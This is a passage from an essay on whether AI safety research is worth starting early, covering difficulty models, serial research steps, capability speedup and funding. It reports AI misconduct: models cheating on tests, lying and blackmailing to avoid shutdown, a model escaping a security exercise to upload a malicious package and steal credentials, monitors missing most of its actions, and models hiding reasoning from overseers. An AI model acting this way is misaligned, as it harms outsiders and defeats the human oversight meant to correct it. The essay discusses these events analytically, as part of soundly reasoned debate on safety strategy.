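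The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection, so that a catastrophe happens only if all four fail. This suggests a way to estimate *p* for alignment research. Suppose each layer has an even chance of failing once the others have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 16, or about 6%. Alignment research matters only if the other three layers fail, so *p* is one in eight, or 0.125. If early work makes alignment one percentage point more likely to succeed, the expected gain is $125 billion. But if each of the other layers is 90% reliable, *p* falls to one in a thousand and the gain falls to $1 billion, half the cost of the programme. Somebody can therefore think that alignment will probably fail and still think that alignment research isn't worth its cost.

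### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to reason about problems like this in a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considered problems that people need to solve only once and that are unlike any they have solved before, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumed that such a problem has a threshold *D* and stays entirely unsolved until people have put in *D* units of work, when it becomes completely solved.

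Nobody knows *D*, even to within a factor of ten. As a test of whether somebody is this ignorant, he suggested that there should be no number *X* for which they give more than a 30% chance that *D* lies between *X* and 10*X*. For such cases he recommended spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a difficulty between 100 and 1,000 is as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance that *z* units of work are enough is:

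log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Suppose alignment requires between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each of the five orders of magnitude in that range equally likely. Then each tenfold increase in total work adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 6. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds about 6 points, but the next 6 points require another 2,000 researcher-years, and the 6 after that require another 4,000.

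The result doesn't depend much on the range. If the upper limit were a thousand times higher, at a billion researcher-years, each doubling would still add nearly 4 points.

The formula also gives a value for *p·d*. The difference that the programme's 10,000 researcher-years make depends on how much work other people do:

| Researcher-years by the deadline after a late start | Chance of success | Gain from 10,000 more |
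|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 21 points |
| 10,000 | 60% | 6 points |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.8 points |
| 500,000 | 94% | 0.2 points |

The value of 0.003 for *p·d* in the earlier example corresponds to a late total of roughly 300,000 researcher-years. If safety research stays a small field until the deadline, that value is much too low.

The first doublings take very little work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 adds the same 6 points as going from 500,000 to a million. This doesn't mean people should hurry to do them, because whoever works later would have done those first years anyway. In his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt makes the value of an extra unit of work proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* now stands for all the work that people will do before they need the solution. A year of research in 2027 and a year in 2034 count equally if both come before the deadline.

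The logarithmic model therefore gives no reason in itself to work sooner. If a funder spends a fixed budget in 2027 instead of 2034, the total amount of work stays the same, and so does the chance of success. Starting early helps in this model only if it increases the total, for example because a researcher would otherwise have spent the year on something else. The date itself can matter only for reasons outside the model, such as steps that researchers can't do in parallel.

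Failure so far is a reason both to keep going and to worry more that the problem has no solution. If a solution exists but 1,000 researcher-years have not found it, the lower part of the range is ruled out, and the next doubling of effort has a 10% chance of success instead of 6%. Someone who began with a 20% chance that the problem was unsolvable should raise it to 29% after the same 1,000 years, and would then give the next doubling a 7% chance.

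Cotton-Barratt listed cases in which the even spread is wrong. If part of the task is routine work that will certainly take 1,000 units, the task can't be completed with less. If a slow but dependable method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when the total reaches that level. He also wrote in 2015 that his conclusions depended considerably on the logarithmic assumption.

The single threshold is a bigger simplification for AI. Garfinkel expected the risk to rise to a peak and then fall, and he thought that many protections would lower the peak even if they were far from sufficient. On that view, partial success is worth something. The threshold may also move, because a method that makes one generation of models safe can fail on the next. Researchers then have to solve a harder version of the problem.

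### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Anyone using Cotton-Barratt's model today is no longer completely ignorant of how hard the problem is. Researchers can now test alignment methods on AI systems that plan and act on their own for hours, and in 2025 many of the results were better than they had expected.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful trial and error. These models cheated on programming tests and lied, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By January 2026 he thought the memo "didn't age well".

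His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies had also worked. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

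Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes two researchers who went further. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argued that models learn to understand human values from their training text, and that developers can fail many times and learn each time because no single new model will be able to take over.

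Dalrymple's new estimate leaves the asymmetry argument mostly intact. If the risk is 5% and early work would remove only a hundredth of it, *p·d* is 0.0005 and the expected gain is $50 billion, still 25 times the cost of the programme. Garriga-Alonso's view weakens the argument more. He thinks current strategies will be enough, and if he is right, *d* is close to zero for further work of the kind he gave up.

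Most of the optimists limit their claims to present systems. Leike wrote that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce, and that his team had made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but thinks the crucial difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the stakes have risen faster than alignment has improved, so the improvement may not be enough.

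Events in the summer of 2026 tested these views. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

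In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real and ran the model again from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

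Some of the follow-up work supports Leike. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. Anthropic found that this was partly because it had trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It had left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). Anthropic concluded that current training methods can probably fix these particular failures, but it called the robust alignment of extremely powerful future models "an unsolved technical challenge".

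The improvement is less steady than the comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs, and the newest models did no better on this test. The rate of attempts to break out of a restricted environment did fall, from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic advises caution about the rates in the simulated exercise, because the auditing system was trying to provoke bad behaviour and a model that decided it was in a simulation was correct.

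The measurement failure matters more for estimating *p*. Leike had relied mainly on automated audits, and Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitors, which reviews a model's actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did during the incident. That monitor could see the model's reasoning, which mentioned a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If audits miss serious failures in systems that people can still understand, good audit scores are weak evidence that less understandable systems are safe.

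Reports from inside the companies in late 2026 were gloomier. In Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks said his field can't yet align AI reliably and can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models, some of which hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

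Mills's article suggests that people who work with the strongest models still disagree about which case they are in. It is poor evidence of how many employees hold each view, because her sources were anonymous and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute the difficulty and told her that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

A problem can also be easy for engineers and still end badly. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives a guess of 10% for the chance of extinction from misaligned AI even then, because people might fail to apply a solution within their reach. The training of Mythos 5 is a small example, since Anthropic already had early versions of the exercises that would probably have helped. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the risk is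 "very elastic to how much people try" and could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. On that view *d* is large, though he was describing a much greater effort than an early start alone would provide.

How far good behaviour in present models should lower *p* depends on how much more likely that behaviour is if the problem is easy. As a rough calculation, suppose the easy, hard but solvable, and unsolvable cases start out equally likely, which is an arbitrary choice. If good behaviour is three times as likely in the easy case as in either of the others, *p* falls from 0.33 to 0.2. The behaviour would have to be eight times as likely in the easy case to lower *p* to 0.1, and about 500 times as likely to lower it to 0.002. If Anthropic was right in 2023 that the worst scenarios may look like the best until very powerful systems exist, the true ratio could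 be close to one, and *p* would barely change.

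## What a late start costs

A problem can be hard but solvable without being urgent. If people who started late could catch up by hiring more researchers, *d* would be zero. The asymmetry argument therefore needs some reason why later effort can't replace earlier effort. People have suggested four: some work takes years no matter how many people do it, early designs are hard to change, AI progress may accelerate, and the warning people are waiting for may be misleading or never come.

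### Steps that have to come in order

A project's serial depth is the number of its steps that people must do one after another. Suppose a safety project has a chain of such steps that takes twelve years, plus 10,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide up. A thousand researchers could do the divisible work in ten years, and ten thousand could do it in one, but neither group would finish the project in less than twelve years.

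METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives a small example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It tests each new model by having it make about 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks. A test takes at least one to two weeks, although the attempts can run in parallel and could in theory finish in about a day. It takes longer because software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers then have to check suspicious results for cheating. Extra reviewers would shorten the checking, but they couldn't start until there were results.

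The chains in basic research may be far longer. In an online discussion about when to do safety work, one participant guessed that the field was as far from the understanding it needed as physics in 1930 was from a discovery made in 1973. In 1930 Paul Dirac had just pictured empty space as a sea of electrons, and in 1973 physicists worked out why the force between quarks weakens at short distances. That progress took 43 years of well-funded work by some of the world's best minds, and the guess did not include the engineering. Somebody objected that nobody can know the difficulty so precisely, since mathematicians have solved David Hilbert's problems at very different times. The first participant then made a weaker claim, which is enough for the argument, that there is a significant chance the research requires a long series of steps that must be done in order.

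Historical examples can make serial depth look greater than it was, though. Those 43 years include a world war and long periods when most physicists worked on other things, so they are an upper limit on how long the chain had to take. The 345 years Alexander cites without a general solution to Pascal's Wager are weaker evidence still, because hardly anybody worked on the problem professionally in that time.

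Ord counted serial depth as a reason to do some work early, but he questioned how early that work had to start. If a chain of sequential steps takes twelve years and AI is forty years away, people can wait twenty-eight years and still finish in time.

The value of a head start depends on how much time a late start would leave. Suppose the chain of work could take anywhere from one to thirty years, with equal probability for each doubling in length. If a late start leaves two years, the chance of finishing in time is 20%, and starting three years earlier raises it to 47%. If a late start leaves twenty years, the same head start raises the chance only from 88% to 92%.

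This calculation assumes that people can take the first steps now. If the third step is to examine a kind of machine that nobody builds until 2033, researchers who begin in 2026 will finish two steps and then wait. AI could also speed up the steps, since METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete, and agents may eventually do much of the safety research. But some steps would still take time, such as training a model, watching how a system behaves in use for a year, or passing a law.

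Building a research field also takes time. The person who brought up Hilbert's problems thought that even a long chain was mainly a reason to reach a large, serious programme quickly, because programmes grow slowly. On that view, some early technical research is worthwhile, but largely because interesting results persuade others to join.

### Designs that set early

Safety may also cost more to add later. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the early internet as an example. Many of its protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, had no security built in, and users still suffer from the omission. The paper also cites Frola and Miller (1984), who estimated for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature near the end costs developers more, and sometimes they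 can't add it and have to release the system without it.

A late start can increase risk if it makes a safeguard reduce performance more than a developer will accept. Suppose competition leaves a developer willing to give up 5% of a model's performance for safety. If a safeguard reduces performance by 2% when the developer designs the model around it and by 20% when the developer adds it afterwards, the model will have the safeguard only if somebody worked on it in time for the design.

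Hendrycks and Mazeika state the comparison with the internet in a few sentences and don't test it. Security was certainly hard to add to the internet late. The 1982 standard for email let any sender claim to be writing from any address. By the time fraud and junk mail had made this a serious problem, a huge number of mail servers relied on the standard and no single company could replace it. Engineers had to add checks on top of it, which helped only to the extent that others adopted them. Web encryption, similarly, was available from the mid-1990s, but most page loads didn't use it until about twenty years later.

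The comparison with the internet mostly fails for faults in a single AI model. The internet's protocols were hard to change because machines with millions of different owners all had to follow the same rules. An AI model has one owner, who usually replaces it within a year. The training data that stopped Anthropic's models from blackmailing people was a late fix, but it took little effort.

The argument works better for what people build around models. A company that lets AI agents read its email, make payments and edit its software will come to depend on their having those permissions, and restricting them later will break working systems. Readable reasoning may be another case. Current safety methods rely heavily on models doing much of their thinking in ordinary language. If developers found it cheaper to let models reason in a form that nobody can read, and the whole industry switched,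 a company that wanted to go back would have to accept a weaker product than its rivals'. A campaign to keep reasoning readable is probably much easier to win before the switch than after it.

The 75% figure supports a modest head start. Frola and Miller were writing about the purchase of aircraft, and "early" there means early in the development of a particular system. The figure is a good reason to involve safety engineers from the start of a model's design, but it gives little reason to begin decades before anyone knows what that design will be, unless later systems are based on earlier ones. Much has carried over from one generation of large language models to the next, but much less will if LeCun is right that developers will abandon them.

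Hendrycks and Mazeika give another reason to start early that doesn't depend on any particular design. They quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that the actions people take in a crisis depend on the ideas "lying around". After an AI accident, lawmakers can require a safety method that already exists, but not one that needs five more years of research. Their example is anomaly detection, which spots inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Researchers began working on it for deep learning several years before 2022, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think this early start made the methods more mature. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much later researchers could have started and still had a method ready.

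### If capability research speeds up more than safety research

MIRI's 2015 post focused mostly on what it called the AI speedup thesis, which holds that machines that match humans at science and technology will probably cause unusually rapid progress in AI, result from it, or both. People who start late would then overestimate how much time they had, and they would have less time between the arrival of algorithms worth studying and the date by which safety work has to be ready.

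MIRI gave four reasons to expect a speedup:

- Progress in automating science includes progress in automating AI research, so AI can help to build better AI.
- If human-level AI is very difficult, people may have to invent other technologies first, and these may speed up the rest of the work.
- Progress may come in jumps. If software gets stuck while hardware keeps improving, the eventual breakthrough will arrive in a world full of cheap computers on which to copy and improve it.
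- As AI becomes more capable, more people will invest in it, especially if developers are racing each other.

These are reasons to expect the last stretch of AI development to be faster than the stretch before it, but not all of them are reasons to expect AI soon. If AI is very difficult to build, or depends on a breakthrough that nobody has made, it may well arrive later than researchers think.

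A speedup that applies equally to everything does no harm by itself. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away and the safety work will take eight. If both go twice as fast, the AI arrives in five years and the safety work is ready in four. But if capability research goes three times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, the AI arrives in three years and four months, eight months before the safety work is ready.

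MIRI doubted that safety work would keep up with capability work. Interest in safety will probably grow as advanced AI comes nearer, but investment in capability may grow just as much. Systems close to superintelligence will have incentives to appear safe, so safety work may look less necessary when people need it most. Researchers could delegate safety work to AI, but they could delegate capability work too, and MIRI thought it would take a special effort to make the safety tasks safe to delegate first.

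There is now good evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) earlier found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

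The difference between these rates is larger than it looks, because each doubling builds on the one before. At the old rate, horizons grow about threefold in a year. At the new one, they grow tenfold. Starting from 27 hours, simple extrapolation gives:

| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | 19 months | 10 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 43 months | 22 months |
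| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 67 months | 34 months |

A planner who relied on the old trend would therefore expect models to reach a working year almost two years later than the new trend implies.

These figures have been hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Weeks later a new model came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the previous best. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". November's figure of 27 hours suggests that her January forecast was about right, although the two figures refer to different sets of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable fraction of their computing power for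 reinforcement learning, but it had not slowed as of November.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

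A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and warns that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than an experienced employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. For tasks at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 would put real work only 18 months behind if it followed the same curve, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which means that real horizons are growing more slowly.

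Some direct evidence supports the first of MIRI's reasons, that AI would help to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

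Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the doubling as strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but he is more cautious about whether progress would then keep accelerating. That would require better models to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more research, and the research to produce better models, all with the same amount of computing power. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computers for experiments makes extra labour nearly useless. A shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

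The cost of a late start depends on whether safety research is falling behind, which none of this yet establishes. The best evidence is about which tasks AI has become good at. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Acceleration may be weaker elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing such tests is a large part of safety work. But capability researchers also need judgment, for example to choose a new direction, so this weakness limits how much AI can help either field. It probably limits safety research more, because a more capable model scores higher on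 benchmarks, while there is no agreed way to score whether a model would be safe if it were more capable.

### Warnings that mislead or never come

Waiting for a clear sign of danger before responding is risky because the sign might not appear until it is too late. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn," in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. In this scenario, every test before that point gives a reassuring result.

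In Alexander's version, an AI can become dangerous without deceiving anyone. Animal brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without developing protection against heroin, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it. A brain that works well in a rat becomes dangerous to a creature that can do chemistry. Similarly, an AI whose goal is peace might pursue it through negotiation while it has only human abilities, then pursue the same goal by other means once greater abilities give it more options.

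The treacherous turn weakens the case for waiting only if early research can produce something better than behavioural tests, such as a theory of which designs are safe or a way to find out what a system is aiming at by examining its internal workings. If people will have only behavioural tests whether they start early or late, both will fail against a treacherous turn. The treacherous turn is then a reason to think the problem is unsolvable, which adds nothing to *d*.

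The record so far is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four break-ins it examined in 2026, so they were not treacherous turns in Bostrom's sense. They fit Alexander's version a little better, since models that had looked acceptable in audits did serious damage when an error gave them new options. They also happened in public view, while people could still correct the models, as someone who favours waiting would hope.

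Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that people who wait for a sign will go on waiting. He began with an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke came into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In a group, each person checks how the others are reacting, but the others are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky claimed that advanced AI will have no such alarm, only warning signs that people will always be able to dispute.

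Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from the history of technology. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the leading experts can be so wrong, everyone else will be further behind, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. These are hand-picked cases, and Yudkowsky admitted that plenty of people have said "fifty years" and been right, but he argued that a forecaster feels the same whether the technology is two years away or fifty.

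He also doubted that the forecasts had much basis. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. In a survey by Grace and colleagues (2017), researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years. Other researchers, asked when every occupation would be automated, gave an even chance within 121 years.

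Nine years later, his main prediction has held up fairly well. He imagined that, near the end, sceptics would point out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and forecasts for advanced AI still range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Naam published his criticism of METR's trend a day after Kinniment and colleagues published their update. The social part of the prediction has held up less well, since many people worry about AI in 2026.

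The essay shows that waiting for general agreement is unwise, but not that evidence is useless to someone who decides beforehand what would change their mind. A funder could have decided in 2017 to spend heavily once AI could do a day's programming, and then done so regardless of whether others agreed. The lack of an alarm does the most harm to work that needs many people to act together, such as passing a law or reaching an agreement between rival companies.

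### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson makes the fullest objection to this in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and in his interview with AI Impacts. He reasons from how other broad technologies, such as energy and transport, developed. On that pattern, many competing firms will sell AI systems of similar ability. The systems will take over one task after another, improving gradually and no faster than customers can find uses for them. People will deal with most problems as they appear, without needing to foresee them long in advance.

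Hanson expects the usual safeguards to go on working. People already depend on employers, landlords and armies that could harm them, and competition within each group limits the harm. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army might stop obeying its owners, but Hanson sees no reason to fear this more than a coup by humans. Where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with a car or a power plant, he would rely on legal liability and insurance.

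Hanson argues that people have usually learned to control a system through detailed knowledge of how it does concrete tasks, which nobody has until the system exists. In the interview, he asked his hosts to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would know nothing useful, and it would be absurd for them to build a research field to work on either problem.

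Hanson allows one exception, which is if progress were extremely "lumpy", so that a few insights suddenly lifted one AI far above everything else in the world. People could act only before such a leap, and because they wouldn't know when it was coming, they would have to start at once. If the leap could come at any time and is on average 200 years away, the chance of it coming next year is half a percent, and Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify doing something. If progress instead consists of many small steps, people can tell roughly how far they have come, and a field that is halfway after seventy years won't finish in the next five.

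Hanson thinks the evidence favours small steps. In every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a small share of all citations. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but no bigger than others in the history of computing. He is puzzled that many people who reject Yudkowsky's story of a sudden leap still want control research to start now, because he doesn't see why early work would be especially valuable if AI progress doesn't come in unusually large jumps.

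### Why gradual progress may still be too fast

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies directly to Hanson's claim that a sudden leap is still the main reason for society to worry about AI now. "Disjunctive" means that any one of the reasons would be enough. Two of the mechanisms above fit that description, since neither depends on a sudden leap. A twelve-year chain of research takes just as long whether AI improves in jumps or smoothly, and the internet's protocols became hard to change during decades of gradual growth.

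Hanson's scenario also assumes that progress will be gradual, a view Google DeepMind broadly shares, and that it will be slow enough for people to respond. Progress can be gradual and still be too fast for that. Locomotives improved over more than a century, so engineers had years to study each fault before the next generation arrived. AI time horizons have also grown fairly smoothly, but they have grown tenfold in a year.

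Suppose people can study a problem properly once the horizon is 27 hours, and have to solve it before the horizon reaches a working year. Both points are arbitrary, and the horizon grows smoothly between them. People would have 43 months at the old growth rate and 22 at the new one. If a solution requires a chain of steps that could take anything from one year to thirty, as in the earlier example, the faster growth cuts the chance of finishing in time from 38% to 18%. Someone who began three years before the problem could be studied properly would have a 46% chance even at the faster rate. Early work can therefore be very valuable even without lumpiness, as long as some of the steps don't depend on seeing the finished system.

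If Naam is right that AI improves more slowly at real work, people have more time than this, and Hanson's conclusion becomes more plausible. Much of what Hanson describes as a dispute about lumpiness is about how much time people need to respond and how much they will have.

A small incident has also tested Hanson's reliance on ordinary safeguards. He wrote that he is not especially threatened when somebody else loses control of their firm, but the people whose systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package had no part in Anthropic's security exercise. Insurance could cover losses of that size, but not a catastrophe that killed the insurer and the claimants, so liability gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Competition between AI systems is a better safeguard, but only if the competitors don't share the same fault, and models trained in similar ways on similar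 data may well have similar faults.

Hanson's case also depended on human-level AI being far off. In 2019 he thought it was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He told AI Impacts that the time to build a field is when the years needed to build it roughly match the years until people will need it, and that a mismatch of a factor of ten would be crazy. On his timeline, safety research in 2019 was too early by that test. On present forecasts, a field that takes ten years to build passes it easily and may already be late. The detailed knowledge he wanted people to wait for is also available now, at least for language models and the agents companies build from them. His objection still applies to work on machines unlike any that exist, because researchers who start today have to guess what those machines will be like.

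## What an early start costs

Early AI safety work can waste time and money if researchers guess wrong about future AI systems. It can also reduce public trust, help developers build dangerous systems sooner, or delay things that people badly want from AI. The simplest version of the asymmetry argument includes only the wasted time and money, but some of the other harms could outweigh the benefit of starting early.

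### Money and careers

Spending on AI risk has grown a lot since Alexander compared it with a boxer's pay in 2015. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves.

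More than half of the 2026 money comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million.

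AI safety still employs few people. Roughly 1,100 worked in the field full-time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest did policy and related work. These figures come from adding up the staff of known organisations, so they are probably too low. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By comparison, Britain had about 690,000 green jobs in 2023.

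The money has good alternative uses. At the earlier figure of $5,000 per life saved by a health programme, $1.85 billion would save 370,000 lives a year. Coefficient Giving already funds global health as well as AI safety, and Manifund reports that when it invests in AI companies, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. The cost of an early start is therefore not trivial, but it is small compared with the largest stakes. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a year of spending at this level would save as many lives in expectation as the health programme if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 22,000.

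Skilled people are harder to replace than money. The funders' total more than tripled in a year, while the number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that few people can judge what to fund. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving has reason to make the job sound important, but the shortage is consistent with the other figures. Safety organisations also struggle to find enough senior researchers to supervise the junior ones now applying.

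Many people who work on AI safety would otherwise have worked in cybersecurity, medicine or ordinary software. Some would have done capability research, so hiring them for safety work may slow AI slightly. Someone who guesses wrong can lose a large part of a career. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2015 that someone who prepares for a 1% chance of AI coming soon will usually find that it doesn't. With better understanding, the chance will then seem to have been zero all along, and twenty years of work will seem wasted even if the decision to do it was sensible.

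Hanson argues for saving because invested money will pay for more work later, a point he repeats in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. At 5% a year, Musk's $10 million would have grown to about $17 million between 2015 and 2026, which is still less than 1% of what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give this year. Spending it in 2015 was better only if it helped bring about the later growth in funding, or paid for steps that later researchers could not have skipped.

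Saving also works badly if research costs rise faster than investments grow. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to raise salaries to compete for the best people. If the cost of hiring a researcher rose by 8% a year while savings earned 5%, a fund that waited ten years would buy about a quarter less work.

Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand before donations increase. The technology news site TNW describes a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving, which assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees pay out 10% a year of the $370 billion they hold for philanthropy. If a twentieth of that giving went to AI safety, it would match everything Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026, and money saved for later would then add little.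 But this giving depends on the value of AI companies, which could fall, and TNW warns that independent scrutiny of those companies is coming to depend on their share prices.

### Alarms that come too early

A false alarm can make people ignore later warnings. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on near-term AI became too large, it would make its supporters seem confident that AI was coming soon. The work might then "look silly" when the threat did not arrive on schedule, and it would be harder to get attention for the more likely case of AI coming later. He thought people could guard against this, but he did not say how.

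Ord raises a more specific version of this worry in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). A forecaster who names a year may mean that the event has a 50% chance of happening by then, but Ord writes that most people take it as the point after which they can start complaining that it hasn't happened.

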